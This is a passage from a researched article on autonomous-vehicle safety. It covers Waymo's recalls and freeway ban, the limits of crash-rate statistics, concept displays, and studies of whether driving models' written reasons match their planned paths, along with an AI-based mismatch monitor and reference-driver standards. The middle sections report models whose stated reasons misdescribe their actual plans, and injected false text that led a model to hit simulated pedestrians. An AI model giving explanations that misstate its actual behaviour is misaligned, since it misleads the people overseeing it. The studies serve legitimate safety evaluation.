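Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow down wherever the car might be in one. It also gave its operations staff better ways to identify planned closures and help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

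California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department said the entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after 18 May. The order applies only in California, despite the article's headline, but Waymo chose to extend the pause to its other freeway markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

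Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The agency has given no date for a decision. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. At the end of November, its driverless cars were still off the freeways.

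### Directions from the police

The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked the way.

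Many drivers have never seen a traffic break, so this case is closer to the rare events. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break but still slowing down and staying behind the police car. Hogan had no rule for this manoeuvre, but a patrol car swerving ahead with its lights on was reason enough to hold back. A planner that treats the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle could choose to pass it. The public accounts do not establish whether the car did this or failed to recognise the police at all.

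In another case, an officer was directing traffic by hand at an intersection. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car followed the officer's directions, something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision occurred. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A person who loses sight of an officer behind a passing truck normally assumes that the last instruction still holds. The car seems to have stopped acting on the instruction when it could no longer see the officer. That would be a failure of memory or tracking as well as planning, but Waymo has not published enough detail to confirm this.

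### Did the software fixes work?

Few recalled Waymo cars go to a workshop, because the company owns the fleet and can update the software itself. The cars' behavior after the update is the useful evidence.

| Recall | Vehicles | Events behind it | Software update | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | 5–17 November 2025 | More violations, and a federal query in November 2026 |
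| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | 16–29 June 2026 | 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | The same 11 incidents | Not ready by the end of November | No driverless freeway service |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision | Completed 6 November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

The figures for the first two recalls come from the federal filings, and those for the November recalls come from Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that puts the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles, which is the number in the June filing. Waymo's count of 12 citations is lower than Austin's 19 incidents because Waymo counted only citations it had tied to this fault.

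On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. It had found that a majority of the reported school-bus incidents came after the update was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles under investigation at 2,895. Violations continued after the update, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer, so a lower monthly rate could still produce more incidents in total. To compare the two periods fairly, investigators would need to know how often the cars met a stopped bus in each.

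The update may also have removed one cause and left others, a possibility NHTSA intends to look into. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

The evidence against the freeway update is stronger. The 13 entries behind the June recall occurred within 38 days, and the 11 incidents after the update occurred within 40 days. The rate could still have fallen, because Waymo may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn and the two filings may not count the same kind of event. But Waymo said in June that it had corrected both recognition and priorities, and its cars still entered closed lanes after that. In November, it kept them off freeways until it had a better remedy, which removes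 the danger to road workers but doesn't solve the driving problem.

### Why a good crash rate says little about rare situations

Waymo's record on crashes is much better than its record in closed lanes. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. Crashes between vehicles at intersections that led to a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The data end in January 2025, before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. Potter reports that the company has more recently claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

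Suppose the 95% figure rests on about 200 million miles. At the human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 42 over that distance, and a 95% reduction would leave about two. If we treat the benchmark as exact, a count of two gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 99% for the reduction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

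But the average combines every situation the cars meet. If f_s is the number of times that situation s occurs per million miles, and p_s is the probability of a serious crash each time, the overall rate is

r = Σ f_s · p_s.

A rare situation has a small f_s, so p_s can be very high without changing r much. For example, a situation might occur once in 10 million miles and lead to a serious crash 1% of the time for a human driver and 10% of the time for a driverless car. It would then add 0.01 serious crashes per million miles to the fleet's rate, about 5% of the human total. A fleet that had no other serious crashes would have 95% fewer per mile than human drivers, despite being ten times as likely to have one in that situation. Over 200 million miles it would have about two serious crashes in that situation, too few to establish a pattern unless somebody was already looking for one.

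The average is more informative about dangers that recur. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Human drivers hit pedestrians often enough to provide a benchmark, and a large fleet will eventually have enough of these collisions to compare with it. No similar benchmark exists for cars that try to pass a traffic break.

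Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn's closed-lane incidents, so those events didn't raise its crash rate. If a car drives at speed through a closed lane without hitting anything, the crash rate is the same whether the lane was empty or a road crew had just stepped out of the way.

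## Can people predict what a learned planner will do?

A safety driver in a test car has a second or two to decide whether to take over. The driver needs to know what this car will do next on this road, and a fleet's crash rate doesn't help with that.

Researchers can measure how predictable a car is. They show a person a situation, ask what the car will do over the next few seconds, and compare the answer with what it does. Let a be the share of situations in which the person is right, and b the share that someone would get right by always giving the obvious answer. Then

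skill = (a − b) / (1 − b)

is 0 for a person who does no better than the obvious answer and 1 for one who is always right. The correction matters because most driving is easy to foresee. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, put straight driving and regular turns at about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. An observer who knows the route and always forecasts an uneventful drive along it would therefore be right about nine times in ten, and one who is right 92% of the time has a skill of only 0.2.

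The score also depends on who is predicting and how exact the prediction must be. An engineer who knows the software may foresee a stop that would surprise a passenger, and it is easier to predict that a car will brake than where it will stop. An engineer can also run the network on recorded or simulated sensor data and read off the trajectory. This works only for situations that someone has already recorded or simulated, so it doesn't help a driver who is about to meet a new one.

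Without other information, people predict what the car will do by imagining what they would do themselves. This works better for a policy kept close to human driving than for other policies. Where that guess fails, an explanation of the car's decisions might help, ideally a faithful one, meaning one that gives the actual causes of those decisions.

### Named concepts inside the planner

Eoin Kenny, then at MIT, and colleagues at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional built the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, to improve such forecasts. They published it in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes the design. The existing planner turns camera and lidar data into an internal summary of the surroundings and then chooses a trajectory. CW-Net goes in the middle. It converts the summary into concept activations,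 which are numbers for how strongly the network has detected things like "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The last stage of the planner then uses these numbers to score the possible trajectories. In simplified notation,

h = f(x), c = g(h), and the car follows the trajectory τ with the highest score q(τ, c),

where x is the sensor data, h the internal summary and c the list of concept activations. A dashboard shows c to the person in the car while the car drives.

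Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, calls these explanations causally faithful, because the final stage acts only on the concepts. Tomov is one of the paper's senior authors and works at Motional. The claim follows from the design, because if only c reaches the scoring stage, the decision can't change unless c does.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to copy the existing planner's decisions, and it performed within 1% of leading planners on driving benchmarks. When CW-Net is part of the planner, the concepts therefore cause what the car does. They are weaker evidence about the existing planner on its own, since two networks can make the same decisions for different reasons.

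The team then put the system in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel and an early experimental planner that had known gaps. In one test the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was no vehicle there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped, so anyone relying on the driver's explanation would have wrongly predicted that it would drive on.

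In another test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The driver concluded that the planner had allowed for the cyclist, but the cyclist activation was low. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. The planner kept choosing unsafe trajectories, and a backup braking system kept overriding them. The driver became more cautious after seeing the display, before anyone knew the full cause.

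The cyclist test also shows why counting correct forecasts is not enough to measure predictability. A driver who expected the car to stop was right every time, and the stops were safe, but the driver's theory of the planner was false. The driver's forecast would have been wrong only when the backup system braked too late or not at all, and that mistake could have killed the cyclist.

The track tests involved few people, so the researchers also ran online studies with real scenes from Las Vegas. Nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts took part in one. In another, the researchers analysed responses from 99 people who passed attention checks, and compared the concept display with information about speed and steering. The concepts improved people's predictions in both studies, including predictions of surprising events in the larger one. The larger study used public-road recordings that Motional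 made with a person driving, so the planner's choices had no effect on what happened next. The studies did not test whether better predictions prevent crashes.

The concept labels on the display may also not match the road. The Rundown notes that the validation results published with the paper include errors in concept classification. Such errors are hard to avoid for concepts that rarely apply. Suppose the car is approaching a stopped vehicle in 1% of moments, and the classifier detects 90% of these but also falsely reports one in 3% of the other moments. Out of 10,000 moments, it gives 90 correct detections and 297 false ones, so its precision, the share of detections that are correct, is 23%.

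Low precision does not refute the claim of causal faithfulness. If the planner brakes because the "stopped vehicle" number is high, the number explains the braking whether or not a vehicle is there. In the cone test, the false detection was the most useful information on the display. But low precision limits forecasting, because a driver can see the road ahead but cannot see in advance where the classifier will go wrong. A concept's name can also mislead. The network may use small differences in the "close to cyclist" number to carry other information about the scene. The number then causes the decision, but its name does not describe the cause.

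According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner. They also say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres for each second a driver spends reading them.

### Changing the written reason and watching the path

Unlike a concept display, which can show only concepts chosen beforehand, a vision-language-action model can write about anything in the scene. But nothing in its training guarantees that the path it plans depends on what it writes. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) survey 171 papers and call the main risk post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that the text may look like reasoning although a separate part of the model chose the action.

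The test for this resembles switching de Haan and colleagues' dashboard lamp by hand. Researchers let a model look at a scene and write its reason. They then replace the text and have the model plan again from the same images. If the path depends on the meaning of the text, a reason to stop should shorten the path and a reason to accelerate should lengthen it. A network may react to any change of wording, however, so the test needs a control. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, subtract the effect of a paraphrase:

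Δ = D(a_edited, a_own) − D(a_paraphrased, a_own).

Here a_own is the path the model plans from its own text, a_edited is the path it plans from an edited version, and a_paraphrased is the path it plans from a reworded version. D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. A Δ near zero means the edit moved the path no more than a rewording did.

They applied five edits to four models: AutoVLA, ORION, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo 1.5. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a dataset built on nuScenes, and 349 from a collection of real driving that NVIDIA published. The table gives Δ in metres. For comparison, its last column gives how far the path shifted when the researchers blanked the cameras.

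| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Text replaced with dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
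| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text in the usual place than on what it meant. Replacing ORION's decision with a different one moved the path no more than a paraphrase did. For Alpamayo 1.5, the meaning mattered more than the presence of text. Deleting the text moved its path only half a centimetre more than a paraphrase did, so it can evidently plan much the same path without a stated reason. But a contradictory decision moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

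Manalu and colleagues also tested the link between the images and the text. They took the object that a model's text gave as the reason, removed it from the camera images, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. The new text never cited the missing object, but the new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, the original text from Alpamayo 1.5 described a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the new text described a nudge to the left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

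*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) tested ORION in CARLA, the simulator that supplied its training data. In most types of scene, the intention stated in ORION's text to speed up, slow down or hold speed matched the car's behaviour 74% to 100% of the time. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres at three seconds ahead. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 81.4% and 0.43 metres. Replacing the text with the word "depicts", repeated over and over, nearly doubled the average shortening to 0.85 metres.

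ORION's text therefore affected its path, but not through its meaning. Of the handwritten texts, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual. The text and the path agreed because both depended on the same images.

In the same simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, the researchers repeatedly inserted a reason to brake for a nonexistent car. After 5.9 seconds, the model had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with its own text. With a nonexistent pedestrian, the difference was 14.9 metres. To check the method, they also removed each model's own text and put it back unchanged, which altered nothing in any of 24 experiments.

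Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. With its own text, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override what the cameras show if the obstacle is not visually prominent enough. Four trials of each kind give only a rough estimate of how prominent it must be. Still, they show that a faithful explanation has a drawback, because an error in the text can cause a driving error.

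### Do the models know what causes what?

Replacing a reason shows whether it affects the path, but the reason may also be wrong about the scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which objects affect the car. In one example, a car goes through a green light while a pedestrian stands by the crossing and a vehicle is parked on the right. The light is "active", because the car would behave differently without it. The pedestrian is "dormant", because they would matter only if they stepped into the road. The parked vehicle is a "distractor", easy to see but irrelevant.

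They wrote 7,285 questions of this kind about nuScenes scenes and tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models on them. Guessing would get 45.8% right. The best model, NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason2, scored 70.6%, and four of the 13 did worse than guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, whose language component is Cosmos-Reason2, scored 36.9%, so its training in driving seems to have lowered its score by 33.7 percentage points. But answers in the wrong format counted as wrong, which may account for some of the drop.

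The researchers also made hypothetical changes to the scenes, such as turning a green light red, and compared each model's path with one of 1,000 reference paths they had constructed for the changed scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's average error was 1.31 metres in the original scenes and 2.70 metres when it had to plan for a hypothetical change.

Across the 13 models, the share of correct answers had a correlation of −0.1 with the size of the planning error in the original scenes, so models that answered better tended to plan only very slightly better. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are decoupled. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible. We therefore can't assume that a model that explains traffic well also drives well.

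### Why the tests of Alpamayo 1.5 disagree

In one scene, Chembu and colleagues also replaced the written reason with several others that called for incompatible manoeuvres, but Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change. This appears to contradict both studies that found an effect, although those two describe its strength very differently.

| Study | Scenes | Change to the text | Effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path |
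|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Simulated roads, unlike its training data | A false reason at every step while the car drove | Up to 20.1 m less travelled in 5.9 s |
| Manalu and colleagues | 349 recorded drives, in its usual input format | A different decision, for one plan at a time | Average shift of 0.48–0.64 m |
| Chembu and colleagues | One nuScenes scene | Several incompatible reasons | None |

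Repetition explains much of the gap between 20 metres and half a metre. Nguyen and colleagues measured single plans before letting the car drive, and the false car shortened those by only 0.39 metres at two seconds ahead. The 20 metres built up because the car kept following slightly slower plans, each slowed by the same false car. The two studies therefore measured effects of roughly the same size on a single plan, although one paper calls the influence strong and the other calls it weak. The paper that calls it weak compares it with the effect of blanking the cameras, which is an extreme change.

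CARLA's rendered scenes also differ from the real camera images that Alpamayo 1.5 learned from. Nguyen and colleagues think this weakened the model's use of images and gave the text more influence, so they treat their figures as upper limits. On one empty suburban road in CARLA, the model got stuck in all four trials, and its text described speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers inserted text giving a reason to accelerate, the model finished the route every time.

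The single nuScenes scene is weak evidence against this. Even if contradictory reasons changed the planned path in half of all scenes, a scene chosen at random would show no effect half the time.

Removing a model's reasoning also differs from contradicting it. Wagner and colleagues deleted the reasoning of several models, or garbled it into nonsense, and found that planning depended on it only weakly. This fits the finding that Alpamayo 1.5 hardly reacts when its text is removed, and it is compatible with the model responding to a clear but false instruction. The text probably influences Alpamayo 1.5's path mainly when it contradicts the images and the images are hard to interpret. Both conditions are likely in unusual situations.

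### Does the text help someone forecast the car?

A planner's stated reason can help people predict its path even if the reason doesn't cause the path. The meaning of AutoVLA's text has little effect on its path, yet when the model wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%). But the text and the path may agree only because both follow from the same images, and nothing ensures that they will still agree in a scene unlike the ones in training.

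Manalu and colleagues found that the direction Alpamayo 1.5 stated matched its path in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as a coin toss would. This may understate the agreement, because they judged direction by the side on which the path ended, which can be the wrong side on a bend. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a bin. The road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Within its lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left, as the text stated.

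Yu and colleagues had people judge 150 pairs of texts and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They first checked the text alone. A text counted as reliable if the scene supported its claims, the manoeuvre was safe and the reason made sense, and 100 of the 150 texts passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made a claim the images did not support, such as describing a vehicle in the next lane as ahead. The texts were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of keeping in lane, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding.

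Of the 100 reliable texts, 74 came with a path that matched the stated manoeuvre. So in about half of the 150 cases, the text was reliable and the path matched it. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates do not describe everyday driving.

Paths were also unsafe more often when they disagreed with the text. Seven of the 26 paths that departed from a reliable text were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that followed one. If disagreement were unrelated to safety, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

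The researchers then built a monitor that passes the text and the path to another AI model, which judges whether they match. Given only the path's coordinates, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 18 of the 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms. When it was also given the path's position within the lane, it found 21 and raised four. Those 25 flags covered seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 safe ones. Even a monitor that judged every match correctly would pass an unsafe path that matches its text.

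Models' descriptions matched their planned paths less often in a collection of unusual real scenes. Wagner and colleagues recorded a thousand such scenes over two years, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. They compared the steering and acceleration each model described with the path it planned. Depending on the model, the path lacked at least one described action in 50% to 97% of scenes. Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA's newer model, planned best of the models tested, but its path included every action it described in only 14% of scenes, compared with 15.9% for Alpamayo 1.5.

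Those percentages are low partly because the researchers check four actions per scene and require all four to match. On average, 61% of the actions that Alpamayo 1.5 described matched its path. If each action matched independently with that probability, all four would match in 0.61⁴, or about 14%, of scenes. A passenger who wants to know only whether the car will brake would therefore get a correct answer in more than 15.9% of scenes.

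When the text and the path disagreed, the text usually described the better manoeuvre. Wagner and colleagues extracted the described actions, fed them to a simple model of the car's motion, and typically got better paths than the networks had planned. That is encouraging for future designs, but it makes the text misleading as a forecast today. A person who reads that the car will slow down and move left around a closed lane has good reason to believe it, because the manoeuvre is sensible, but the car may hold its speed and drive straight on.

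### Enforcing stated facts with a rule

If a true statement may have no effect on a network's output, an engineer can add a rule that the output must satisfy. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Steering* with Drive-JEPA, an end-to-end planner that proposes 32 paths and scores them. They left the planner unchanged and had a separate vision-language model fill in a fact sheet on each scene, including the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the distance the car could safely travel.

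They gave the facts to the planner in two ways. In one, extra trained components received the fact sheet as an input and could use it however their training had shaped them to. In the other, a fact check rejected any path that broke one of five rules. A path had to

- stay within the stated free width, with half a metre of tolerance,
- keep at least half a metre from other road users,
- stay out of oncoming lanes,
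- stop before the line at a red light, and
- end no more than three metres beyond the stated free distance.

The planner then chose among the paths that were left.

The test used difficult scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, and a score that combines safety and progress. The planner alone scored 41.2. A trained component that re-ranked its paths scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them. A retrained version of the planner's output stage scored 39.4 with the facts and 40.8 without them. Neither difference was statistically clear. Both components were weak even without the facts, so a better design might still be able to use them.

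The fact check raised the score from 41.2 to 43.6, but rejecting a path could help even if the stated fact were irrelevant, for example because the planner's next choice happened to be more cautious. To test this, the researchers ran a control that switched to the next-best path in the same scenes without using any facts. The fact check scored only 2.0 points higher than this control (95% confidence interval −0.1 to +4.2). With exact facts from maps and annotations, the margin was 3.6 points (1.7 to 5.6), so correct facts seem to help, but it is uncertain whether the model's own facts do.

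Those facts were often wrong in important cases. On real images, the model missed about a third of red lights. The fact check changed the path in 1,221 of the difficult scenes, and the stated fact matched the simulator in 40% of those 1,221. Extra training made facts about lights, stop lines and distant vehicles more accurate, but the gain from the fact check fell from 2.4 points to 1.2.

The rule helps people predict the car's behaviour in a way that the written reasons do not. Anyone with the fact sheet knows that the car will avoid paths that conflict with the stated facts, and an investigator can trace each rejected path to a particular statement. But neither can tell from this which of the remaining paths the planner will choose. However, if all 32 paths break a rule, the planner's original choice goes ahead anyway. This seems most likely in a scene for which the planner has no good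 proposal.

### When the situation is new to the car and the observer

An explanation shown during a manoeuvre helps people predict later cases of the same kind, but not a situation new to everyone, because there is no earlier case to learn from. In the cone test, people learned from the display that the planner was reacting to an imaginary vehicle. They could then predict another stop at the same spot, but nothing had given them reason to expect the first one.

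The vocabulary may also lack a term for something new. CW-Net has no activation for an object that nobody labelled, and Jain and colleagues point out that a hazard outside the fact sheet cannot affect the choice of path. Written reasons aren't limited to a fixed list, but they depend on the same perception that the new scene may confuse. In the fact-check study, the model's stated free distance was within two metres of the truth in about nine out of ten common types of scene, but only about half of the rare ones. An observer who has never seen such a scene will also find it hard to notice the mistake.

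A mismatch can still be a useful warning. The safety driver who saw a low cyclist activation did not know what the car would do, but knew enough to distrust it. However, an unsafe plan does not always come with a mismatch. Yu and colleagues collected 15 unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes in which Alpamayo 1.5 had written a reliable reason. In five of them, the planned path matched the reason, so a reader would have had no mismatch to warn them that the plan was unsafe.

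## How can an unusual response be judged safe when there is no human response to compare it with?

Yu and colleagues relied on people to identify those 15 plans as unsafe. Human review is practical for a few hundred plans, but a developer who simulates millions of manoeuvres needs a criterion that a computer can apply. Resemblance to human driving is a popular one. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, calls a policy human-like if its behaviour is statistically consistent with that of human drivers. That comparison is impossible in situations where no human has driven, and where only a few have, a rare manoeuvre scores badly even if it is good.

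The four main methods are to compare the car with a model of a good driver, check it against written rules, calculate whether it always has a safe manoeuvre available, or have a person or a trained network grade it. None of these requires a recording of a human in the same situation, but each depends on human judgement in some other way.

### A model of a good driver

UN Regulation 157 (2021), which covers automated lane keeping, forbids reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation uses a simulation of "a skilled and attentive human driver" to determine which collisions are preventable. A broader UN regulation followed in June 2026 and requires automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026).

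Applying such a standard by computer requires writing the driver as a program. Regulation 157 contains two such driver models. One reacts when a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane. It allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and 0.75 seconds for moving to the brake, then brakes at 7.6 m/s² if a collision is less than two seconds away. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes earlier and in proportion to the risk.

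*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested two official models of a "competent and careful" driver, one with a fixed reaction time and the other called the Fuzzy Safety Model. The study used 38 real near-crashes in which a car had cut in and the driver behind had braked in time, and replaced the driver's braking with each model's. The model with the fixed reaction time generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 events. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked much earlier than people did. The comparison slightly favours the humans because it leaves out drivers who crashed, but only three of the 685 events in the original search were crashes. A car could therefore outperform the fixed-reaction-time model and still do worse in an emergency than the people in these recordings. Neither model can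 steer, so neither can be used to judge whether a swerve is safe.

Waymo's model driver, NIEON, can brake and steer. The name stands for non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict. To model such a driver, Waymo first had to define reaction time. In a laboratory, the clock starts when a light comes on, but *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no such moment. A car that drifts out of its lane becomes alarming gradually. NIEON therefore uses two moments: T₁, when something first contradicts what the driver expected, and T₂, when the need to act is plain. The response time is

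R = α + β(T₂ − T₁),

where Waymo estimates α and β from recordings of human crashes and near-crashes. Suppose α is 0.4 seconds and β is 0.7. The model driver then responds in 0.75 seconds to a car that shoots out within half a second, and in 1.8 seconds to one that drifts across for two. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering α, and that it uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

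Once NIEON responds, the simulation tries braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, then keeps whichever ends best. A real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcome, so this makes NIEON harder to beat.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested Waymo's software and then NIEON in 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In each conflict, another road user had done something unexpected.

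| | Collisions avoided | Reduction in estimated risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software | 12 of 16 | 93% |
| NIEON | 10 of 16 | 84% |

A lead of two collisions is weak evidence. If the results differed in only two conflicts, chance alone would favour the same driver in both half the time. Scanlon and colleagues also report a lower injury risk with Waymo's software in every conflict, but where both the software and the model driver avoided the collision, there was no injury risk to compare. Waymo (2022) reported results comparable to or better than NIEON's in its larger programme of tests, but Waymo wrote the model driver and the tests as well as the software.

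Comparison with NIEON also covers only a small part of driving. The model starts with the tested car's speed and position at the beginning of the conflict, so the comparison doesn't assess how the car drove before then. If no conflict arises, there is nothing to compare. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise scenario tests in general for centring on collision avoidance and neglecting the rest of good driving. A test of collision avoidance would not have flagged the Waymo cars that drove through empty closed lanes. If a car swerves or stops to avoid one vehicle and is then hit by a third, Kusano and colleagues leave out the later collision because they would have to guess how the third driver behaves. This omission matters for unusual manoeuvres because they are especially likely to surprise a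 third driver.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON, the Reference Driver or ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD plans its own manoeuvres, whereas NIEON picks from three fixed ones. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying model. The simulated driver imagines several futures for the other car and at first favours those in which that car obeys the rules. A measure of surprise builds up as events depart from what the driver wants and expects, and when it reaches a threshold, the driver looks for a new plan. Each candidate plan loses points for collisions, for leaving the lane or the road, and for harsh braking or steering. The model can therefore generate a response to a situation even if nobody has recorded a human response to it.

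A model of a human driver may not be a good standard for judging a driverless car's response. In one test, an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane at an angle that left no obvious escape. Most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6%. The original model describes people well, but it is a lenient standard, since a driverless car that crashed in four runs out of five would meet it. The version that considers more plans sets a stricter standard but no longer represents a person. Recordings of human driving can't determine how much better than a human a model driver should be, so its designers have to decide.

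### Distances that a car must keep

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets conditions on distance instead of simulating a driver. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, rules out a guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot stop other cars from steering into it. RSS has the weaker aim that the car should never cause an accident.

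The best-known condition applies when one car follows another. During the response time, the rear car may still be accelerating. It then brakes only moderately, while the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car must be far enough back to stop in time even so. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum distance, which in simpler notation is

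d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B.

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration, b is the least braking it will apply, and B is the front car's hardest braking. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The minimum distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres, slightly more than a two-second gap.

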